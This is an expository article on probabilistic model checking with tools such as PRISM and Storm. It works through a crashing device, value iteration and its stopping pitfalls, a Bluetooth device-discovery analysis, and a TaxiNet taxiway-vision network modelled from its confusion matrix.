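# Probabilistic model checking of systems with learned components

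## What a probabilistic model checker computes and what it needs

Probabilistic model checking is a method for computing the probability that a system will do something, such as fail within an hour or deliver a message before a deadline. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model in which some steps happen at random, and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called the model checker then computes the probability that the model meets the requirement. It accounts for every run the model allows, including rare ones. A thousand trials of the real system would give only an estimate, and would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million runs.

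*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the earliest work to the 1980s, when the aim was to show that randomised algorithms were correct. Engineers have since applied the method to wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers and satellites. Many safety standards set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and a checker produces numbers that an engineer can compare with them.

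Probabilistic model checking was developed for hand-designed systems. Many systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour is fitted to data, such as a neural network that reads camera images. Model checkers need a finite model and known probabilities, and a learned component comes with neither. How serious this is depends on exactly what the checkers compute, which a very small system can show.

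Kwiatkowska and colleagues name three mature general-purpose tools. PRISM, which they develop, is free software first released in 2001; it reached version 4.11 on 9 October 2026. Storm is an open-source checker, about ten years old, that has a reputation for speed and a Python interface. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) give a tutorial on it in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. The Modest toolset is a family of analysis programs built around its own modelling language, also called Modest.

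### A device that may crash

Suppose a device attempts a job. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, crashes the device with probability 0.02, and has no effect with probability 0.08, in which case the device tries again.

This is a Markov chain: a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. The device has three states, which one can call trying, done and crashed. In general a Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, and a number P(s, t) for every pair of states, the probability of moving from s to t in one step. For each s these numbers sum to 1. Labels mark the states that matter for the requirement. (There are also Markov chains in continuous time, whose transitions happen after random delays, and the checkers handle those too.)

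In PRISM's modelling language, which Storm also reads, the device looks like this:

```
dtmc

module device
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [fast] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [stop] s>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "done"  = s=1;
label "crash" = s=2;
```

The first word declares a discrete-time Markov chain. The variable `s` holds the state (0 for trying, 1 for done, 2 for crashed) and starts at 0. Each line that begins with square brackets is a command. The word in the brackets names an action, the condition for applying the command comes before the arrow, and the possible outcomes and their probabilities come after it. In the outcomes, `s'` is the value of `s` after the step. The first command describes an attempt, and the second leaves a finished or crashed device as it is. The last two lines label states.

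Let x be the probability that the device ever crashes. The first attempt crashes with probability 0.02. With probability 0.08 the device returns to its starting state, where its chance of crashing is again x. Hence x = 0.02 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.0217. This is slightly higher than the crash probability of a single attempt because each retry can also crash. Such a number is usually called a reachability probability, the probability of ever entering a given set of states, or of entering it within a fixed number of steps.

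A larger chain has one such equation per state, which sets the state's value to the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Before solving these equations, the checker uses only the graph of possible transitions to find the states whose probability must be exactly 0 or exactly 1. PRISM has two algorithms for this, Prob0 and Prob1. This step saves time and also determines values that the equations leave open. For example, the equation for the state "done" is x = x, which every number satisfies, but graph analysis fixes the value at 0 because no path leads from "done" to a crash.

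Elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations, scales badly to large systems, so the tools approximate. The commonest method is value iteration. It starts with the value 0 for every undecided state and applies the right-hand side of the equations again and again. For the device this gives 0.02, then 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0216, then 0.02173, and the values creep up on 0.0217391. Each has a meaning of its own: as Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, describe the method, round k yields the probability of reaching the target within k steps. The chance of a crash within two attempts is therefore exactly 0.0216. (PRISM keeps the name value iteration for models with choices and solves plain Markov chains with a family of related methods, one of which amounts to the same arithmetic here.)

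### Requirements as formulas

Engineers often need requirements more complicated than "ever crashes", and for these they use PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hansson and Jonsson proposed for Markov chains in 1994. A PCTL state formula is true or false in a state. It can be a label, a combination of formulas with "and", "or" and "not", or a statement about probability. A path formula is true or false of a single run. `F "crash"` holds if the run eventually reaches a crash, and `F<=2 "crash"` holds if it does so within two steps. `G` means "always", `X` means "in the next state", and `U` means "until", as when a run stays in one kind of state until it reaches another.

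The operator P joins the layers. The formula

```
P<=0.03 [ F "crash" ]
```

is true in a state if the runs that start there and eventually crash have a total probability of at most 0.03. For the device it is true, since 0.0217 is below 0.03. The formula `P>=0.98 [ F<=2 "done" ]` is false, because two attempts finish the job with probability 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972. Replacing the bound by `=?` makes the checker return the number itself.

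Since a P formula is a state formula, one P formula can contain another. In an example from PRISM's manual, the inner formula defines a state as safe if the system can return to base within 10 time units with probability at least 0.99, and the outer formula gives the probability of never leaving the safe states. Beyond PCTL, the tools compute expected values, such as the average number of attempts (1/0.92, or about 1.09, for the device), and accept linear temporal logic, which suits requirements about the order of events over a whole run.

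### Adding a choice

Suppose the device also has a slow mode, in which each attempt succeeds with probability 0.50, fails without crashing with probability 0.495 and crashes with probability 0.005. If the device always uses this mode, its crash probability is 0.005/0.505 ≈ 0.0099, less than half the earlier figure, though it retries far more often.

Which mode the device uses is a choice and has no probability. A Markov chain has no room for that. A Markov decision process, or MDP, does: in each state something picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. In the code, the first word becomes `mdp` and the module gets one more command:

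```
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.50:(s'=1) + 0.495:(s'=0) + 0.005:(s'=2);
```

Two commands now apply when `s` is 0, and PRISM treats them as alternatives.

A policy is a rule that picks the action in each state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain, in which events have well-defined probabilities. A policy's choices may depend on the whole history of a run, so even this small MDP has infinitely many policies. For example, running the device fast once and slowly ever after gives a crash probability of 0.0208, while running it slowly once and fast ever after gives 0.0158. The checker computes the minimum and maximum crash probabilities over all policies, written `Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]` and `Pmax=? [ F "crash" ]`. Here the minimum is 0.0099, for always running slowly, and the maximum is 0.0217, for always running fast.

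The model checker finds the minimum and maximum probabilities without listing policies. In each round, value iteration for an MDP computes the value of every action in every state and keeps the smallest or largest value for each state. For the minimum, the first round compares 0.02 for fast with 0.005 for slow and keeps 0.005. The next rounds give 0.0075 and 0.0087, approaching 0.0099. For reachability without a step limit, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. With a limit on steps or cost, an optimal policy may also have to track the steps taken or the cost so far.

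Whether an engineer needs the maximum or the minimum probability depends on who makes the choice. If an operator or an unpredictable scheduler picks the mode, only the maximum gives a guarantee, which is that the crash probability is at most 0.0217 whatever they do. If the engineer programs the choice, the minimum is the relevant number, and the checker can also output a policy that attains it. For a formula with a probability bound, PRISM requires the bound to hold for every policy. `P<=0.01 [ F "crash" ]` is therefore false for this MDP, although a device that always runs slowly would satisfy it.

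An engineer can also check other properties of the Markov chain induced by an optimal policy. Always running slowly takes 1.98 attempts on average, compared with 1.09. The tutorial by Volk and colleagues gives another example, the children's board game Orchard, in which players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The best policy wins with probability 0.63. Under that policy, the players pick all the cherries with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 under a policy optimized only for picking all the cherries.

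### When the probabilities are only known as ranges

In practice, the crash probability of 0.02 used so far may come from tests. Fifteen crashes in 750 attempts give a point estimate of 0.02, a single number with no indication of its possible error. They also give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.03, a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time.

An interval MDP puts such ranges into the model: each transition carries a range of possible probabilities instead of one number. Let the fast mode's crash probability lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03, keep the retry probability at 0.08, and let success absorb the difference. The command becomes

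```
  [fast] s=0 -> [0.89,0.91]:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + [0.01,0.03]:(s'=2);
```

A device that always runs fast now crashes with a probability between 0.01/0.92 = 0.0109 and 0.03/0.92 = 0.0326. The point estimate comfortably met the requirement of at most 0.03, but the worst case violates it. If the confidence interval is among the 5% that miss the true value, the computed bounds may also miss the true crash probability.

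The algorithm here is robust value iteration, which works like ordinary value iteration except that each round first finds the worst (or best) probabilities within the ranges. A greedy method finds the worst case by giving every successor its lowest allowed probability, then distributing the remainder to the successors with the highest current values first. In the device's case the lowest probabilities are 0.89, 0.08 and 0.01, which leaves 0.02 to distribute. All of it goes to the crashed state, which has the highest value, 1. The update is then 0.03 + 0.08x, and successive rounds give 0.03, 0.0324 and 0.03259, approaching 0.0326. In a larger model, the worst probabilities can change from round to round as the values change.

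With both modes available, a PRISM query specifies whether to minimise or maximise first over the policy and then over the probabilities. `Pminmax=?` gives the lowest crash probability that a policy can guarantee when the probabilities are the worst the ranges allow. The answer is 0.0099, from always running slowly. It is still 0.0099 when the probabilities are the best the ranges allow, because fast mode would do better only with a crash probability below 0.0091 per attempt, and its range starts at 0.01. The uncertainty therefore doesn't change the best policy here, but it does in an example from PRISM's manual. A robot can take a slow route that succeeds with probability 0.8 or a fast one whose success probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The best policy takes the slow route when planning for the worst case and the fast route when planning for the best.

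The unknown probability may have one fixed value, or it may vary within its range from attempt to attempt. Volk and colleagues note that both interpretations give the same answer for expected costs and for reachability without a step limit.

Small ranges in a model's probabilities can produce a wide range in the result. In the Orchard game each face of the die has probability 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let each vary between 5/36 and 7/36, an error of about 17% either way, the best achievable chance of winning changed from 0.63 to a range of 0.43 to 0.80. They observe that the dice then have a much larger influence than the player's strategy. Some of that width is an artefact, though, because an interval MDP allows the probabilities to be chosen separately in every state, as if a loaded die could change its bias with the position of the game instead of keeping the same one throughout. A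 parametric model avoids this by writing the unknown number as a symbol shared by all states, but the computations are much harder.

### Knowing when to stop

Value iteration approaches the exact answer but never reaches it, so the checker needs a stopping rule. Checkers usually stop when two successive rounds differ by less than a threshold, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in PRISM. This is harmless for the fast device, since each round cuts the remaining error to 8% of what it was.

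A worse device succeeds with probability one in a million on each attempt, crashes with the same probability, and otherwise tries again. It therefore eventually crashes with probability 0.5. Value iteration estimates this probability as 0.000001 in the first round and just under 0.000002 in the second. The difference is slightly less than 10⁻⁶, so a checker that uses 10⁻⁶ as its threshold for the absolute difference stops there, with an answer that is too small by a factor of about 250,000. A small change between rounds can mean that the values are close to the correct answer or that they are converging slowly.

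PRISM's default settings would catch this particular case, because they measure the change relative to the value and report an error after 10,000 rounds without convergence. They miss others. Quatmann and Katoen built a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75 and ran it through PRISM and Storm with a precision of 10⁻⁶. Both returned 0.7248. A precision of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is closer but comes with no stronger guarantee. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the problem also affects benchmarks and real-life case studies. Value iteration approaches the true value from below, so if the target is a crash, stopping early makes the system look safer than it is. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls it surprising that, until about a decade earlier, standard value iteration in popular checkers gave only such lower bounds, with no sound rule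 for when to stop.

Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege proposed, repairs this by running value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The lower sequence starts at 0 and the upper one at 1. For the fast device the two close in quickly:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.028 | 0.0064 |
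| 3 | 0.021728 | 0.02224 | 0.000512 |
| 4 | 0.021738 | 0.021779 | 0.000041 |

The true value lies between the bounds in every row, so the checker can stop at any point and report its largest possible error. If it stops when the bounds are less than 2ε apart and returns the midpoint, the answer is off by less than ε. In this example the gap is also the probability that the device is still trying after that many rounds, which is why the bounds converge slowly for systems that tend to take many rounds to finish. On the MDP where plain value iteration returned 0.7248, interval iteration in both tools was correct to within 10⁻⁶ after about 300,000 rounds.

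In an MDP, the upper bound may never converge to the true probability. Suppose the device may also wait, an action that leaves it in the same state with certainty. The upper bound on the maximum crash probability starts at 1, and because waiting preserves a state's current value, the bound stays at 1 forever, even though a device that only waits never crashes. A set of states in which a policy can keep the system forever is called an end component. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives the standard remedy for maximum probabilities, which is to collapse each maximal end component into a single state before the iteration begins, keeping only the actions that lead out of it.

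Later methods get a guarantee with less computation. Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration tracks two numbers per state, the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided, and derives a lower and an upper bound from them. For the fast device, the probabilities after one round are 0.02 for a crash and 0.08 for undecided. Of the runs decided in that round, a share of 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.0217 crash. The undecided runs are back in the same state, so the same share applies to them, and one round is enough to get the exact answer, 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.0217 = 0.0217. With many undecided states, the shares differ, and the smallest and largest give the bounds. On a large set of benchmarks, sound value iteration was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration. Optimistic value iteration instead runs the plain method until it seems to have converged,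 guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess with another round. For the device, one might guess 0.02174. Another round turns that into 0.0217392, which is lower, and this proves that the guess was an upper bound. If the test fails, the method has to try again, in some cases many times.

PRISM has offered interval iteration as an option since 2017, but its manual still lists plain value iteration as the default for MDPs. The alternatives are policy iteration, which improves one policy step by step, and linear programming. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) attributes the preference for value iteration to its speed and ability to handle large models, and *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that most entrants in tool competitions use variants of it. A published probability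 is therefore worth checking if the method isn't stated, especially when the probability is just below a safety limit. For relatively small models, PRISM can calculate with exact fractions, which also removes rounding errors.

### What the model has to supply

All of this rests on four conditions, which the device meets so easily that one may not notice them.

The model must have finitely many states. PRISM's ordinary variables are Booleans and bounded integers, and the number of possible states multiplies with each added variable. The full Orchard game has 22,469 states, and ten variables with ten values each would allow ten billion. When a model grows too large, one can use statistical model checking, which estimates the result by simulating many runs. Quantities such as position or speed vary continuously, so the modeller has to replace the real system with a smaller model, called an abstraction,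 for instance by dividing the range of speeds into a few bands. An abstraction is conservative if the bounds computed from it are sure to contain the true probability. Not all abstractions are conservative, and a careless choice of bands can hide the speeds at which the system fails. Finiteness also limits what a result covers. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations are worst for a randomised network algorithm and supported the conjecture with model checking, but each check covered only one network of one size. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a proof for all sizes took more than ten years.

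The next step must depend only on the current state. Suppose the device heats up, so that every attempt after the first crashes with probability 0.12 and succeeds with probability 0.80. Its chance of ever crashing is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.12/0.92 = 0.0304. A tester who had measured only first attempts would put 0.02 into the three-state model, compute 0.0217 and approve a device that exceeds the limit of 0.03. No algorithm can detect this error, because the computation is correct for the model it received. The remedy is to include the missing history in the state, here by splitting "trying" into "first attempt" and "later attempt". Recording a longer history takes more states, which makes the first condition harder to meet.

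The model must also contain the probabilities, as numbers or ranges. In a hand-written system, some of them follow from the design. For example, a protocol that picks one of eight delays at random uses each with probability 1/8. Others, such as the failure rate of a part, have to be measured, so the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the measurement.

Finally, the requirement has to refer to labelled states. "Crash" works because the variable `s` records crashes. A requirement about overheating would need a variable for temperature. The checker can't verify a requirement such as driving considerately until somebody defines it as a condition on the variables.

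Learning can enter such a model in three places. A learned perception component turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into an estimate of the state of the world. There are far too many possible images to list, so the modeller includes only the probability of each kind of misreading, which has to come from tests. The errors may also come in runs, since a network that misreads one frame will probably misread the next, almost identical one. Such runs conflict with the assumption that the next step depends only on the current state. A learned policy picks the actions. If there are finitely many states, the modeller can run the network on each of them, record its choices and check the induced Markov chain like any other. If the states are continuous, as for a network that steers by exact position and speed, the first condition fails. Learning can also supply the probabilities themselves,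 as in a football study that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, where researchers estimated from match data how likely the ball is to move from one area of the pitch to another. The states are then finite and easy to label, but it is uncertain whether there is enough data behind each probability and whether the next match will resemble the ones in the data.

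## A system written by hand: Bluetooth device discovery

When a phone looks for a wireless headset, the two devices have not yet agreed on a radio channel and have to find each other by trial and error. *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery* (Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) uses PRISM to compute how long this takes. Nothing in the procedure is learned, because engineers wrote every rule into a public standard, and a modeller can copy the rules into a Markov chain almost line by line. All four conditions from the previous section therefore hold, although the analysis still took considerable ingenuity.

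### How two devices find each other

Bluetooth devices hop between 79 frequencies to avoid interference, and use 32 agreed ones for discovery. The protocol divides time into slots of 312.5 microseconds. The sender, the device searching for others, transmits on two frequencies in a row, listens for a reply on the same two, and moves on to the next pair. It covers 16 frequencies in 32 slots (10 milliseconds) and then repeats them. Every 1.28 seconds one of the 16 changes, and every 2.56 seconds the sender switches to the other half of the 32.

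The receiver hops between frequencies much more slowly than the sender. It listens on one frequency for 36 slots, long enough for the sender to go through its current 16 frequencies, then sleeps for 2,012 slots and listens again. Every 1.28 seconds it moves up by one frequency. When it picks up the sender's message, it replies two slots later, then waits for a random time before listening again. If two receivers reply at the same moment, their messages interfere, and without the random wait this might keep happening.

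How soon the devices meet depends on how the two cycles happen to line up, which is hard to work out by hand.

### From the standard to the model

The rules appear in the edition of the standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published, IEEE (2005). A receiver must reply 625 microseconds after the message, which is two slots. It must then draw a random number, which may go up to 127 if the receiver listens often enough, and stay away for that many double slots. In the PRISM model this becomes a single command, here slightly simplified:

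```
[reply] r=2 & y=0 -> 1/128:(r'=3)&(y'=0)
                   + 1/128:(r'=3)&(y'=2)
                   + ...
                   + 1/128:(r'=3)&(y'=254);
```

The variable `r` records what the receiver is doing (2 for replying, 3 for waiting), and `y` is a countdown in slots. The command has 128 outcomes, one for each number the receiver may draw. It is the only random step in the model.

The other variables follow from the rules in the same way. The sender's variables record whether it is transmitting or listening, its frequency, its place in the long sequence of frequency sets, and how often it has repeated the current set. The receiver's variables record its frequency and the time until that frequency changes. One more variable counts replies. No rule leaves a device a choice, so the model is a Markov chain, not an MDP.

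Duflot and colleagues chose some details of the model themselves. The standard allows a receiver to start listening as rarely as every 2.56 seconds, and they chose 0.64. According to a comment in their code, they did this to keep the random choice small, because from 1.28 seconds upwards the largest number that can be drawn is normally 1,023. The standard also requires a wait of at least the drawn length, while the model uses exactly that length. The model has only one receiver and leaves out radio noise and clock drift. The results hold for devices with these settings and no other radio signals around them.

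### Seventeen billion starting points

When the receiver first listens, the sender may be at any point in its cycle and the receiver's clock may have any value. Multiplying the numbers of possible values gives 2 × 16 × 2 × 16 × 128 × 4,096 × 32 = 17,179,869,184 initial states, where the last two factors are for the receiver's clock and frequency. A second receiver's clock and frequency would multiply the total by another 131,072, and its position in its cycle of sleeping and listening would increase the total further.

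This is the state-space explosion, the main practical obstacle in model checking. A checker drops combinations of values that never occur in a run, but usually far too many remain.

A common way to make a model smaller is to divide every number in it by the same factor. That fails here because the protocol mixes waits of thousands of slots with steps that take a single slot. Duflot and colleagues instead looked for stretches in which nothing uncertain happens. For example, if the receiver is about to listen without receiving anything and then sleep, the model can jump over the next 2,048 slots in one step and add them all to the elapsed time. In one experiment, this and some smaller simplifications cut the model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the checking time from over 15 hours to 2 seconds.

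The jump depends on a long handwritten formula that predicts whether the next attempt to listen will succeed. According to a code comment next to the step that uses the formula, the receiver will hear something "unless I have done something wrong". A mistake in the formula could change the computed times without causing an error message.

The model was still too large for their workstation, so they split it into 32 smaller models, one for each frequency on which the receiver might start.

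### Storing the model as a decision diagram

According to *Bluetooth Device Discovery*, the PRISM web page that carries the code, the 32 models average 3.4 billion states each if the sender waits for one reply and 56 billion if it waits for two. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take about 450 gigabytes in the second case, and the workstation had one gigabyte of memory.

PRISM can avoid listing the states by using decision diagrams. Miner and Parker explain these in *Symbolic Representations and Analysis of Large Probabilistic Systems* with an example of three processes, each in state 0, 1, 2 or 3. A process in state 1 is changing shared data, so at most one process may be in state 1 at a time. An ordinary list would contain the 54 of 64 combinations that satisfy this. A decision diagram is a graph in which one looks up a combination by taking the processes in order and following,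 at each node, the branch for that process's state. If the first process is in state 0, 2 or 3, the same combinations are allowed for the other two, so these three branches can lead to the same node. The diagram needs four nodes, plus two end points for "allowed" and "not allowed". With ten processes there are 1,048,576 combinations, but the diagram needs only 18 nodes, because the rest of a lookup depends only on whether an earlier process was in state 1.

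Each node in PRISM's diagrams tests one bit, so it has two branches. Some of the diagrams end in numbers instead of yes or no, so the diagrams can hold transition probabilities and computed results as well as sets of states. Techniques that use such diagrams are called symbolic, while explicit techniques store each state or transition separately.

For one reply, the average diagram had 13,713 nodes and took up 268 kilobytes. For two replies, there were 16 times as many states, but the diagram grew 132-fold, to 1.8 million nodes. The size of a diagram depends on how regular the model is and not directly on how many states it has. The random wait after the first reply can shift the two cycles against each other in 128 different ways, which probably makes the two-reply models less regular. PRISM built each one-reply model in under a minute and checked it in a second or two. Each two-reply model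 took 80 minutes to build and 165 minutes to check, which comes to more than five days for all 32.

The size of a decision diagram can change enormously with the order of its variables, and finding the best order takes a great deal of computation. Arithmetic on decision diagrams is also often slow. Kwiatkowska et al. report in *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* that explicit storage is often orders of magnitude faster when the model fits into memory, and they developed a hybrid of the two approaches.

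### What the analysis found

For each initial state, PRISM computed the expected time until the sender has its replies, then found the smallest and largest values. One reply takes between 2 slots and 8,229 slots (2.57 seconds). These times are exact because nothing random happens before the first reply. On average over the random wait, two replies take between 0.046 and 5.18 seconds.

PRISM also returns the initial states that lead to the worst case, so one can trace how it arises. In one example, the receiver listens on frequency 1 just as the sender drops that frequency from its current set of 16. By the time the receiver has moved to frequency 2, the sender is using sets that don't include it. The same happens once with frequency 3, and the receiver succeeds only on its fifth attempt, after sleeping four times.

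The analysis also compared two versions of the Bluetooth specification. Under version 1.1, a receiver ignored the first message, waited a random time, and replied only to the second, to avoid collisions. Under version 1.2, it also replies to the first message, which takes only two slots and may well succeed. The table gives the probability that the receiver sleeps at most the stated number of times, assuming all initial states are equally likely.

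| Sleeps, at most | Version 1.2, one reply | Version 1.1, one reply | Version 1.2, two replies | Version 1.2, two replies, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.455 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.596 | 0.591 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.849 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change mostly shortens the longest waits. The chance of a reply without any sleep rises only from 0.461 to 0.500, but the maximum number of sleeps falls from eight to four, which saves about 2.5 seconds in the worst case.

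The last column shows that the wait for the second reply depends on the wait for the first. The chance of two replies without a sleep is 0.455. Assuming the waits were independent would give 0.500 × 0.500 = 0.250, which is too low by almost a factor of two. A receiver that didn't sleep before its first reply has a 91% chance of not sleeping before its second, because it next listens one frequency higher, and the sender is usually transmitting on that one too.

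### Simulating instead

Duflot and colleagues obtained some results for up to five replies but could not cover all the initial states. The usual alternative for models too large to check is statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and counts how many meet the requirement. The computer stores only the current state of the current run, so the size of the model hardly matters. The method also works for any system we can run, even if nobody can write down its states.

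The sampling error shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows. If the true probability is p, the error after N runs is proportional to √(p(1−p)/N). Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 runs, and estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 960,000. A sequential test can need far fewer runs if the goal is only to decide whether a probability lies above or below some limit. It checks after each run whether there is enough evidence to decide, and tends to stop early when the true value is far from the limit. PRISM offers such a test alongside three methods for estimating the probability.

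Jegourel points out in *Rare Event Simulation with Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking* that rare events are hard to estimate by simulation. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes nearly 400 million runs. If a thousand runs produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 0.003. Importance splitting helps by dividing the path to the rare event into stages that are each fairly likely and estimating one stage at a time, but someone has to find suitable stages first.

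In the Bluetooth model, the longest expected time for two replies arises from just 518 of the 17 billion initial states. A simulation that picks its starting points at random would need 33 million runs, on average, to begin in one of them even once. It would also need a probability for each starting point, and the standard doesn't supply any. The checker needs none to find the worst case. (The table does assume equal probabilities, so its figures are less secure than the 5.18 seconds.)

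Simulation has a similar difficulty with choices, because each run of an MDP has to settle them. A plain simulation therefore estimates the probability under one policy, not the maximum or minimum over all policies. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider the statistical approach particularly suitable for Markov chains without choices and for requirements with a time limit.

### Where the ingredients came from

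The Bluetooth model has finitely many states because the protocol's designers divided time into slots and used a fixed list of frequencies. A neural network also has finitely many possible inputs, but a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible values. Decision diagrams are unlikely to help. They stay small when one or two facts about the values read so far determine the rest of the result. A network typically adds up thousands of inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, so two different images will rarely give the same partial sum, and few of the diagram's nodes can be merged.

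The standard also specifies that a device must store its clock, its frequency and a countdown. If the model's state includes these, the device's future behaviour doesn't depend on anything earlier. A neural network may misread several images in a row because of low sun or a dirty lens, but its weights contain no list of such conditions for a modeller to turn into variables.

The probability of 1/128 comes from a random draw that the standard prescribes. (When Duflot and colleagues also computed energy use, they took the power consumption of a device from an earlier publication.) Most trained networks that process images make no random draw and always give the same answer for the same image. How often such a network is wrong therefore depends on how often each kind of image comes up where it is used, which can't be determined from the network's weights. Many classifiers attach a score between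 0 and 1 to each answer, but this score is also computed from the image, and an answer with a score of 0.99 may be wrong far more often than one time in a hundred.

Finally, the requirement refers to the variable that counts replies, and the protocol defines what a reply is. For a network that detects pedestrians, the corresponding label would be "a pedestrian is present and the network has missed them". Nothing inside the network marks that state, so someone has to establish separately what was in front of the camera, for instance by annotating the images by hand.

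## A network that reads a taxiway for an aircraft

The Bluetooth analysis took its probabilities from a published standard. No standard lists the error probabilities of a neural network, but anyone with enough labelled test data can estimate them by counting how often the network is wrong. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

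TaxiNet receives a picture from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers by these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. This repeating cycle of perception, controller and physical system is called a closed loop. Boeing supplied two safety requirements. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line, because it would then have left the taxiway, and its heading must never be off by more than 35 degrees, because it would then be hard to steer back.

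The network has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In their model, Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position and heading. They fill in the table from 11,108 test images whose true position and heading are known.

### From images to a table

The model must have finitely many states, so it divides the position into five classes: centred (within 1.6 metres of the line), left or right (up to 4.8 metres), and far left or far right (up to 8 metres). It divides the heading into three classes: straight (within about 11.7 degrees), left and right. Position and heading each have one more value, which marks a violation of the requirement.

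A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how often the network gave each answer. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives an estimated probability. For example, the network recognises a straight heading with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. In PRISM the table becomes three commands, shown here with plainer variable names:

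```
[] heading=0 -> 0.675:(seen'=0) + 0.304:(seen'=1) + 0.021:(seen'=2);
[] heading=1 -> 0.043:(seen'=0) + 0.957:(seen'=1) + 0.0:(seen'=2);
[] heading=2 -> 0.377:(seen'=0) + 0.107:(seen'=1) + 0.516:(seen'=2);
```

Here `heading` is the true heading (0 for straight, 1 for left, 2 for right) and `seen` is the network's estimate. A second set of commands does the same for position. Adding simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement gives an ordinary Markov chain.

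The probabilities account for differences in light, weather and anything else that can vary between two pictures taken from the same spot. The size of the table depends only on the number of classes, so the method works for a network of any size. It requires running the network but not looking inside it. Developers usually compute confusion matrices anyway.

### Two steps by hand

Păsăreanu and colleagues printed the complete PRISM code in an extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). The model is small enough to work through two steps with a calculator.

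The aircraft starts centred and straight, so it should go straight. But the network reads a straight heading as left in 30.4% of cases, and the controller may then turn right to correct a deviation that doesn't exist. Misread positions cause unnecessary turns too. If the estimated position and heading imply opposite turns, the controller goes straight. Over all combinations of the two estimates, the first action is straight with probability 0.614, right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121. Most of the left turns must come from misread positions, because the network reads a straight heading as right only 2.1% of the time.

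After an unnecessary right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. A further right turn would violate the heading requirement. The controller makes that turn only if the network misreads the heading as left, which has a probability of 0.107, and the position as centred. The two misreadings occur together with a probability of about 0.037. After an unnecessary left turn, a further left turn would require the network to misread a left heading as right. It never did so in the test images, so the probability in the model is 0. The chance of a heading error by the second step is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.0098.

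The failure rate of nearly one in a hundred after two steps, which would be alarming in a real aircraft, shouldn't be taken at face value because the model is coarse. A single turn shifts the heading by a whole class, about 23 degrees, and an aircraft 12 degrees off counts the same as one 34 degrees off. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their model of the aircraft's movement as simple and leave its validation in simulation to future work. They report that Boeing was more interested in trends than in exact probabilities. For instance, the confusion matrices showed that the network does worse when the aircraft is heading right than when it is heading left, and Boeing began retraining it.

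PRISM can extend the same calculation to any number of steps, and thirty steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because a separate planner divides the route into stretches, and the system only steers from one waypoint to the next. The risk still adds up over a route. If each stretch had a failure probability of 0.01, the probability of at least one failure in ten stretches would be about 0.096.

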